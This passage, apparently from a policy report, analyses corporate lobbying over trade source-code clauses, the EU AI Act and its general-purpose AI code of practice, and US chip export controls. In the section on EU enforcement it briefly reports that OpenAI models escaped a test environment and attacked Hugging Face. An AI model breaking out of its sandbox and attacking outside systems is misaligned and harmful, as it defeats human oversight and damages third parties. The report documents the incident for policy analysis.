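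As an exception, a regulator or court may still require a company to hand over code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. Whether this exception covers an AI audit depends on the kind of audit.

| What a government might require of a foreign developer | Likely position under the USMCA clause |
|---|---|
| Let officials test the finished model and record its answers | Allowed, because nobody needs to see the code |
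| Hand over code after a suspected violation | Allowed under the exception |
| Show training code to a regulator before every release | Uncertain: this is a condition of sale, and a routine check may not count as a specific inspection |
| Show training code to private auditors or foreign inspectors | More doubtful, because the exception is for a country's own regulators and courts |

AI makes the source code clause harder to interpret. Much of a model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training rather than written by a programmer. A lawyer could argue that weights are not source code, or that they are part of an algorithm that the clause protects. Trade tribunals have not settled the question.

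A law can be written to fit within such limits. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities may see a high-risk system's source code only if they give reasons, need the code to check compliance, and have already found that tests and documents are not enough. This looks more like a specific investigation than a general right to read code. A future law that relied on reading code before release would be harder to fit within the limits.

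The software industry's associations campaigned for these clauses. They had a legitimate reason, since a company can lose its product if its code leaks. Trade law also gave them good access. The private-sector committees that Congress created in 1974, which Putnam described, include one for the digital economy, whose members can read confidential negotiating texts. In Strasbourg, by contrast, companies had to comment from outside the drafting group. In 2023 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published emails, released under freedom of information law, in which US officials consulted lobbyists for Amazon and Google on digital rules for a planned Indo-Pacific agreement.

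The American government already had its own interest in the subject, because officials worried that China was using market access to obtain technology. But China belongs to neither agreement, and the clause limits regulators in Canada and Mexico, whose governments had not been accused of stealing code.

### The American reversal at the World Trade Organization

The United States had also promoted a source-code ban in talks on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In October 2023 it withdrew support for the ban and for proposed rules protecting the flow of data across borders. The office of the US trade representative, Katherine Tai, said that many countries were reconsidering their approach to data and source code, and it wanted to leave "enough policy space" for the debate. Warren, trade unions and consumer groups had argued that such rules would let technology companies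 use trade law to escape regulation at home.

Business groups tried to get the decision overturned. On 7 November a broad coalition wrote to the White House's national security and economic councils, with a copy to Tai, who had made the decision. The signatories included SIIA and the chip industry's association, along with groups representing retailers, drug companies and insurers (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023). They wrote again the following April, complaining of a "retreat from digital trade protections" and pointing to support from both parties in Congress (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). Chamber of Progress signed the second letter.

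In a February 2024 letter to Blinken, Tai and the commerce secretary, published by the ACLU (2024), several civil liberties groups wrote that a free and open internet and protection from harmful technology "can – and must – be achieved together", rather than treating the issue as a choice between companies and regulators.

The Biden administration did not restore the proposals. In July 2024 about 80 governments agreed on a WTO text without a source-code clause, but the United States still did not join.

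American officials gave the same reason for their position at the WTO and in the treaty talks in Strasbourg, which were going on at the same time. They did not want to commit the country abroad while Congress was still deciding what to do at home. The resulting position suited the technology associations in Strasbourg but went against them at the WTO, even though the lobbying there was heavier and more public. This makes it more likely that the officials meant the reason they gave, including in Strasbourg.

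The associations were less consistent. SIIA wanted binding international rules on digital trade in November 2023, but in January 2024 it opposed such rules on AI because Congress was still debating the subject. SIIA could reply that Congress, in passing the USMCA, had already approved a ban on governments requiring access to source code, but had approved nothing similar on AI. Still, the associations were not defending Congress's freedom of action as a general principle.

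### Digital clauses in the new trade deals

President Trump's second administration brought the ban back, mostly in bilateral agreements made under the threat of tariffs. Its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia bars the country from requiring American companies to hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. Malaysia also promised not to impose digital services taxes, which governments charge on the local revenue of large online companies, and to exempt American cloud and social media companies from payments into a domestic fund. It must consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement would endanger essential American interests.

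Other deals cover this subject less. In November 2025, South Korea agreed that its rules on online platforms and network usage fees would not discriminate against American companies. Indonesia's agreement, signed in February 2026, restricts digital services taxes.

None of these deals needed a vote in the US Congress, so the president alone decided what the United States would ask for. That makes a company's access to him or his trade officials more valuable than it would be for a treaty that needed the votes of 67 senators. The partner governments did need domestic approval, but they had to weigh the digital clauses against the tariffs their exports would otherwise face. A tariff on all of a country's exports makes having no agreement worse for that country. This can enlarge its win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home, enough to include clauses it would reject on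 their own.

### Tariff threats against other countries' digital rules

In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American companies, which had asked for help. In January Mark Zuckerberg had announced that Meta would work with Trump to push back against foreign governments going after American firms, and had complained publicly about EU fines.

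Canada was the first to give way, over its 3% tax on the revenue that large digital companies earned from Canadian users. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and two days later Canada said it would drop the tax. Technology companies had lobbied against the tax for years, but American opposition didn't depend on Trump or his relations with them, since the Biden administration had opened a formal trade dispute over it in August 2024. Canada had kept the tax despite that dispute, but it had more to lose in 2025, when its whole trade relationship with the United States was at risk.

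The EU conceded less. In a joint statement of 21 August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network fees, which would have made companies such as Netflix and Google pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic, and both sides agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its data centres. The statement was not legally binding and did not mention the AI Act. The Commission insisted that its digital laws had not been up for negotiation.

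Four days later Trump threatened countries with new tariffs and restrictions on chip exports if they kept digital taxes or digital laws that he considered discriminatory. Bloomberg reported that Zuckerberg had raised digital taxes with him at the White House the week before. The gap between lobbying and government action is shorter here than anywhere in the record of the Strasbourg talks, and the lobbying concerned a specific demand. But Trump had been making similar threats since February, so the meeting is more likely to have affected the timing than the policy.

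The EU enforced its rules despite the threats, fining Google €2.95 billion in September for abusing its position in online advertising. In November the Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. American companies and officials had criticised these requirements and the EU's code for AI models, but dozens of large European companies had publicly asked for a delay in July, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. American pressure was one reason for the proposed delay among several, and the record doesn't show how much it mattered.

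American companies were already lobbying European officials through trade channels before Trump's return. In March 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) sent a single letter about the AI Act to Blinken, Tai, the US commerce secretary and two European commissioners, who jointly ran a transatlantic council on trade and technology. This resembles Grossman and Helpman's case of lobbies active in both countries.

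In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Other laws still allow tariffs against unfair foreign trade practices, but they usually require an investigation first, which makes the threat slower to carry out. The ruling also gave countries less reason to honour concessions they had made to avoid the emergency tariffs.

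### How a trade clause can limit a later AI agreement

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, have a trade agreement that bans demands for source code. A and B later sign an AI treaty that requires inspectors to read a developer's training code before the developer may sell a powerful model. A and B can agree that the newer treaty takes priority between themselves, but their agreement doesn't bind C. If A insists on inspecting a developer from C, C can bring a trade dispute and, if it wins, put tariffs on A's exports. A can exempt developers from C, but then its own developers will ask why they must open their code when foreign competitors need not. If most frontier developers are based in C, the exemption would also mean that the inspections cover very little.

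The invented agreement from the section on lobbying shows what this does to a win-set. There, public welfare changed by 8x − x² at strictness x, and a government facing no lobbying accepted anything from 0 to 8. Now suppose that any strictness above 4 requires access to source code and would bring retaliation that costs the country 15. Below that point nothing changes. Above it, the government accepts x only if

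8x − x² − 15 ≥ 0

which holds up to x = 5. The win-set shrinks from 0–8 to 0–5, exactly as it did when AI companies lobbied the government against the agreement. This time no company has to lobby against the AI agreement. The industry's earlier work on the trade clause is enough, and it continues to have an effect after the officials and lobbyists who wrote the clause have moved on.

Governments have ways around this. Most trade agreements have general exceptions for measures needed to protect life or health, though a government that relies on one may have to persuade a tribunal that no milder measure would have worked. Exceptions for national security are easier to use, and the one in the USMCA largely lets each country judge its own security needs. AI inspections justified by the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons would be more likely to qualify for a security exception than inspections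 meant to prevent discrimination in hiring. Negotiators could also add a sentence to future trade agreements exempting AI safety inspections, as long as inspectors keep the code secret.

A trade clause that permitted inspection but punished leaks could help an AI agreement win support at home. It would address developers' most reasonable objection to inspection, which is that a foreign government might pass their code to a competitor. A flat ban on inspection, by contrast, lets companies refuse without giving a reason.

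## The European Union's code for general-purpose AI

The EU could accept weak wording on companies in the Council of Europe's treaty because its own AI Act would bind them anyway. But companies had also tried to influence the AI Act, and they later tried to influence the code of practice that spells out what developers of AI models must do to comply with it. Several drafts and lobbying papers are public, so readers can trace some requests from a company's position paper to the final wording.

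### The dispute over foundation models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal regulated particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and largely left out the underlying models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of "foundation models", which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI models. Parliament's text would have required developers to show regulators how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

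The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council of the EU, which represents national governments and is separate from the Council of Europe. These talks are private, but companies followed them closely. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), which draws on documents released by the Swedish government, describes a 134-page paper that Meta sent to governments. Meta's paper had the same layout as the negotiators' working document, except that the column for agreed wording contained Meta's suggestions. On 13 October, Microsoft sent governments a paper responding to a plan to regulate models in tiers, four days before the press reported the plan.

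Under that plan, the strictest duties, possibly including regular checks by independent auditors, would have applied only to the most capable models. In the second week of November, France and Germany asked the Council to drop the plan, and the Parliament's negotiators left the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said that at that point he would have given the Act at most a 10% chance of passing, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

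On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models, Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", in which developers would sign codes of conduct and publish a "model card" explaining how each model works. The codes would bind only the companies that signed them, with no penalties at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

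The Council's voting rules gave this paper a lot of weight. An EU law normally needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have about 47% of the population. Blocking a law takes at least four governments, so they needed only one more to join them.

The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks, and all 27 governments approved it in February 2024.

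| Who asked | Request in 2023 | What the Act says |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Italy | A code instead of binding duties, with no penalties at first | Binding duties from August 2025, a code to help companies meet them, and fines from August 2026 |
| Microsoft | No mention of independent experts | Developers may evaluate their own models |
| Microsoft | Duties only for the most capable models | Safety duties only for those models, but documentation and copyright duties for others too |
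| Google | No separate tier for advanced models | The separate tier remains |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta | No duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Developers must publish a summary of what they trained on |
| Google and Meta | No reporting of environmental impact | Developers must record energy use, but only for regulators |

The companies and the three governments got rid of the stricter parts of the Parliament's proposal, and lawmakers put off most of the detail until after the Act had passed. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, describes this outcome as a victory for self-regulation through codes. This overstates it, because the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs a code.

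### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

The two companies most closely linked to the French and German positions were small. Mistral had 22 employees and was a few months old. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after it was founded, and Mistral and another start-up, Dust, attended a dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the French state announce a policy based on it the next. The remark is unusually direct evidence of access, though it doesn't mention the AI Act.

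Mistral's lobbyist was Cédric O, a former minister. Wei and colleagues describe his move to the company. As a minister in 2022, O said that Europe needed more regulation of AI, even if that made its rules differ from American ones. In 2023 he helped to organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would harm the continent's competitiveness. His change of view doesn't show that he changed the government's position.

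In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and senior officials between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. Its lobbying papers argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than models, and the German government took up the argument. Microsoft and OpenAI had already made the same case in Brussels, so the government's position doesn't show that the argument came from Aleph Alpha. The German economy ministry also already wanted a more visible role in AI in April, before those meetings began. Both governments hoped for a national competitor to the American companies, and the start-ups gave them a specific reason to object to the rules.

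Some people involved in the talks thought Mistral was doing American companies' "dirty work". Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. But the two companies' interests partly differed. The Act's safety duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Corporate Europe Observatory thought in March 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed that threshold. The duties therefore applied to OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, but not yet to Mistral. Mistral's chief executive called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

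### A voluntary code under a binding law

The Act describes developers' duties only briefly. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers that come with such models' capabilities, but doesn't specify how. The code of practice provides the missing detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few that train the most advanced ones.

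Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the code, which reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines.

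The binding AI Act gave the code's drafters bargaining power by raising what Putnam calls the cost of no agreement for companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proving compliance without the code would cost a developer €15 million a year. The developer would then be better off signing any code that cost less than that to follow. Without the Act, refusing would cost nothing, and the company would sign only for the sake of its reputation.

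The companies had bargaining power too, because the Commission wanted their signatures. Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Oueslati, a researcher on AI governance, argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that officials had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it. A company could therefore press for a weaker text by threatening not to sign. The drafters were in much the same position as the negotiators in Buzard's model, who concede just enough to stop a lobby from fighting an agreement. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was conceding more than it needed to, because it could have made the code official without any signatures.

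### Who took part in the drafting

Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups that wrote the code. The Commission's AI Office organised the process, which began in September 2024 and involved almost 1,000 participants.

Model developers had better access than other organisations. They had their own workshops with the chairs, and 15 of the companies invited, nearly half, were American, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Around 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to participants, never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, they submitted questions in advance and voted on which the chairs should answer. They couldn't speak without permission or write in a chat, though they could react with emojis. Civil society groups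 got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

Nemitz and Oueslati add that in the final stage the Commission met separately with a few leading American companies and showed the latest text only to them. The human rights group WITNESS also criticises closed-door talks with industry in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, although it calls the finished code a significant step forward.

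Google made the opposite complaint to the Commission, that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. It was right about the numbers, though a seat in a small workshop gives a participant more influence than one in a crowded online meeting. Separate workshops for developers also had a practical justification, since developers know which tests they can run and would have to follow the code. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

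The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Accenture, which works with several large developers, owned another. The third, the think tank CEPS, had technology companies among its paying members. The consultants prepared meetings and, according to people involved, summarised written comments for the drafters. The investigation found no case in which a summary left something out to a client's benefit. A professor of public management whom the investigators consulted said that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

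The Commission did not answer the investigators' questions before they published. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later defended the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. This describes the process fairly, but critics complained that some stakeholders had done much more of the designing than others.

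### How the duties changed between drafts

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation came out in April 2025, so its finding that the companies had weakened the code applies to the third draft. The final version moved back towards the earlier drafts on some points and further from them on others.

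| Duty | First two drafts | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of large-scale discrimination | Required | Only if foreseeable and specific to the model's advanced capabilities | Not on the list of named risks, but developers must consider threats to fundamental rights when looking for others |
| Check other firms' datasets for copyright problems | Due diligence | Reasonable efforts to get adequate information | No such duty |
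| Prevent copyright infringement by the model | A ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output | Technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing use in the company's terms |
| Have independent experts test the most capable models | Yes, with few details | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |

The evidence of company influence is strongest on discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for the assessment of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" risks to become optional, and the next draft made that change. But the drafters may have had their own reasons. The Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the most capable models, whereas even a fairly simple program can discriminate among job applicants, and other parts of the Act already cover hiring software.

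Members of the European Parliament protested after the third draft and urged Virkkunen to reject, "if necessary", a code that failed to protect society, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The final code requires developers to consider a broad set of possible harms, including harms to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic for their model. It also names four risks that every developer of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Developers must therefore consider discrimination again, but they have much more discretion over it than over the four named risks.

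Companies pushed hardest on copyright, according to one non-profit participant. Google and Microsoft argued that the early drafts would force them to prove their innocence in copyright disputes. The drafters first softened and then removed the duty to check datasets obtained from other firms, which helped any developer that buys or downloads collections of text instead of gathering its own. Writers had wanted a list of every work used in training, so that they could check whether developers had respected their refusals to let their work be used, but they did not get one. The Commission's separate template for training summaries covers only main sources.

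Companies did worse on outside testing. Microsoft asked legislators in 2023 to remove references to independent experts, and the US government suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The Act lets developers test their own models, as companies wanted. But the code, which experts drafted, requires outside evaluators for the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

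The transparency chapter changed least in substance, because the Act had already fixed most of its content. The final version gathers the required information, including the energy used in training, into one standard form. Companies that build products on a model receive part of this information, and the AI Office can request the rest, but the public doesn't automatically see any of it.

The drafting also left questions open. The safety chapter requires companies to say who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. More than a year after the code was published, the European Commission was still working out what this meant in practice in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Signatories belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code, so they continue to have a say in what it requires.

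### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's September 2026 list had 21 full signatories and still included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu or any other large Chinese developer.

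Meta refused to sign the code. Its policy chief said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Earlier that year, in a confidential paper about the second draft, Meta had called the text "regulatory overreach". Nemitz and Oueslati say that Meta had already announced in February that it would not sign. Corporate Europe Observatory describes Meta's position at that stage as a refusal to sign without major changes, which would make it more of a bargaining demand. The later concessions on copyright and discrimination did not persuade Meta to sign.

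Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency duties. It said that other parts of the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions went too far, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed all three chapters but warned that the EU's rules could slow AI development in Europe, partly by departing from existing copyright law or exposing trade secrets.

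### The American letter and the European call for a pause

In April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the code too burdensome and pushing for a pause in implementing the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). President Trump had threatened tariffs over European digital rules two months earlier. The letter's arguments resembled those of American companies, but it arrived after the third draft, which already contained the best-documented concessions. The final text also kept outside testing, so it was not weaker in every respect. If the letter had an effect, it probably made the Commission more eager for American companies to sign. After the code took effect, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing them to do so.

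European executives also asked for a pause. In early July 2025, the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies, called for a two-year delay to the Act's main duties, including those for general-purpose models. A separate open letter from start-ups had appeared days earlier. According to BeBeez, the coalition's signatories included the founders of Mistral and Black Forest Labs and large firms such as Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy. Mercedes-Benz mostly uses AI in its products, so it had more to fear from the Act's rules on high-risk uses than from the code. Mistral signed the code within weeks of asking for the delay.

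The Commission publicly rejected a pause at first. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. In November the Commission proposed to delay other parts of the Act.

### The Digital Omnibus and the start of enforcement

The delay was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. The part that amends the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act's rules on high-risk uses were due to apply. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and rules for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment also added two bans, so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, calls it misleading to say simply that the EU delayed the AI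 Act.

Different groups wanted different parts of the package:

- Both European and American companies wanted the delay to the high-risk rules, and the late technical standards gave the Commission a reason of its own.
- Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation" of industrial AI that product safety laws already cover. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backed easier rules for industry, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. His Social Democratic coalition partners urged their members of the European Parliament to resist, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported.
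- The new bans cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent. They were not in the Commission's proposal, and legislators added them during the negotiations.

LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals with the positions of large technology companies and treats matches as a sign of the companies' influence. The match on the delay to the high-risk rules is weak evidence, since European companies had asked for the delay too.

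The delay also weakens one defence of the code, which is that discrimination didn't need to be on its list of named risks because the Act's rules on hiring and credit covered it. The postponement left a 16-month gap in that coverage. Other European laws against discrimination still apply, but they don't require developers to check their systems in the same way.

The duties for general-purpose models were not delayed, and the AI Office's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand documents, test models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time.

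The office had an immediate reason to use these powers. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The code gives signatories five days to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, but in July the office could not yet punish late reports.

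The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies either to have signed the code or to be following its three chapters another way. If so, the code has become the standard even for companies that refused to sign it, and Meta gained less from refusing than it might have hoped. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. By early December the Commission had not announced any fines under these powers.

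### What the EU can now offer other governments

The code could help the EU in international talks because most of the large American developers already follow it. If another government proposed the same duties, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have little extra work and could not easily argue that the duties were impossible to meet. An American negotiator could cite their signatures to reassure Congress, much as endorsements reassure legislators in Milner and Rosendorff's model. But the signatures are weak evidence that the companies would welcome the code as a treaty. They signed because a binding law made refusal expensive, which shows only that they preferred the code to the alternative. Nemitz and Oueslati expect the code to spread without a treaty, because American courts might treat a company that ignored it as careless.

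US companies' acceptance of the code also hasn't ended their government's opposition to it. In September 2026 the administration had leading AI companies sign a White House pledge with no legal force. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the pledge with the fines that the same companies face in Europe. None of China's large developers has signed the code, and Chinese companies have no record of working under it comparable to that of US companies.

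The EU now asks for less on copyright and discrimination than in the code's first draft, but on the most dangerous models it asks for more than the Act spells out, including outside testing. This may suit international talks, because Washington and Beijing have shown some interest in serious incidents and safety tests but much less in European copyright law. The companies' lobbying may therefore have shifted the EU's position towards subjects on which agreement is more likely, although nothing in the drafting record suggests that anyone intended this.

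The EU has since renewed its push for a global pact on AI. Officials hope that the Democrats' victory in the US midterms will make agreement easier, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen is pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, while Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening to work with Congress. The safety chapter would be a natural starting point for such a pact, unlike the copyright chapter, which even companies willing to accept the safety duties objected to.

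Other governments would want to know whether companies comply with the code. Three European research groups, in an open letter that Uuk also summarises, warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, a government that agreed to hold its own developers to the code would be relying on Google's or OpenAI's account of its own conduct, with a few dozen officials in Brussels to check it.

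## Chipmakers, cloud providers and export controls

The United States has leverage over China because American companies design the most advanced AI chips and Chinese companies want to buy them. Exporters need a US government licence to sell those chips to China, so Washington can offer licences in exchange for concessions such as rare-earth minerals, soybean purchases or, in principle, limits on AI. It has less to offer once it has granted the licences.

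A company that gets export controls loosened changes what American negotiators can offer, even if it never mentions an international agreement. A company that helps Congress write the controls into law also changes what they can offer, because the president can then no longer trade the controls away.

### The controls since 2022

The Biden administration introduced the main export controls in 2022, and the Trump administration began to ease them for China in 2025, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

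| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences become compulsory for sending the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits cover the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 rules |
| December 2024 | New controls cover the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends limits to most of the world, starting in May |
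| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| May 2025 | It announces the repeal of the Diffusion Rule |
| July and August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 again, for a share of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | A Commerce Department rule lets officials approve H200 sales case by case |

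The early export rules limited chip performance, and Nvidia responded each time by designing a chip that fell just below the limits. It designed the H20 to meet the 2023 limits. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's raw calculating speed, but its memory is nearly as fast, so it is better at running trained models than at training new ones. The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government has not licensed for China.

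### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days, divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. More than 100 other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Israel, each faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States.

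Nvidia called the rule "misguided", and Oracle, which rents out computing power abroad, criticised it more harshly. In February 2025, Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the caps but keep the security standards for data centres, arguing that countries in the middle group would otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and spend more on enforcing it, though it also suggested letting countries with secure data centres buy more chips.

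The Commerce Department announced the repeal on 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying. Nvidia and Oracle had asked for it, but so had many others. Several governments in the middle group had complained about their status. Trump was in the Gulf that week announcing large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which the caps would have restricted. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also opposed the rule. The repeal removed the security standards as well as the caps, which was more than Microsoft had requested, so officials were evidently not just following the cloud providers.

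Nothing comparable has replaced the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July 2026 that it was not "worth replacing", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He also defended a decision made days earlier to loosen controls on the United Arab Emirates. Washington now bargains over chips country by country. This gives it more freedom with each government, but it no longer has a common set of security conditions that could have formed the basis of a wider agreement.

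### The H20 ban and its reversal

The H20 case shows the limits of access as well as its value. On 4 April 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club where seats reportedly cost $1 million. NPR reported a few days later that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after Nvidia promised to invest more in the United States. But at about the same time, the government told Nvidia it would need a licence for every H20 sale to China. The company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on chips it could no longer sell.

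Huang kept lobbying in public and in private. He argued that the controls had failed because they had encouraged Chinese rivals, and he met Trump on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the ban had lasted about three months. Officials began to issue licences in August, after Huang and Trump met again and Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

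The government changed its position after the lobbying, and the change matched a specific request. Taken alone, that is good evidence of influence, but two members of Trump's cabinet gave another explanation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had included the H20 in its trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the chip a "negotiating chip" in the talks. China had restricted rare-earth exports in April, and American carmakers were running short of magnets. The United States therefore had much to lose without an agreement, which gave it a reason to offer China something whether or not Huang asked.

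Both explanations can be true. The trade talks gave Washington a reason to make some concession, while Nvidia's argument that the H20 was harmless, and even useful to American interests, may have affected which concession Washington chose. The revenue share supports neither explanation over the other. It isn't quite a contribution in Grossman and Helpman's sense, because the money was to go to the Treasury rather than a politician's campaign, but it gave the government a financial interest in sales it had banned for security reasons.

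### The GAIN AI Act and the split between Nvidia and its customers

The next dispute was in Congress, over the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under arms embargoes. Its supporters presented it as a way to "serve American buyers first" during a shortage, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). They wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades, and the Senate included it in its version that October.

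Nvidia argued that the measure would restrict competition around the world and was unnecessary, because the company would never deprive American customers of chips. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reports that Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the measure. Anthropic also supported it, while the White House lobbied on Nvidia's side. Huang met Trump and Republican lawmakers in Washington on 3 December 2025, and news emerged the same day that negotiators had left the measure out of the final bill.

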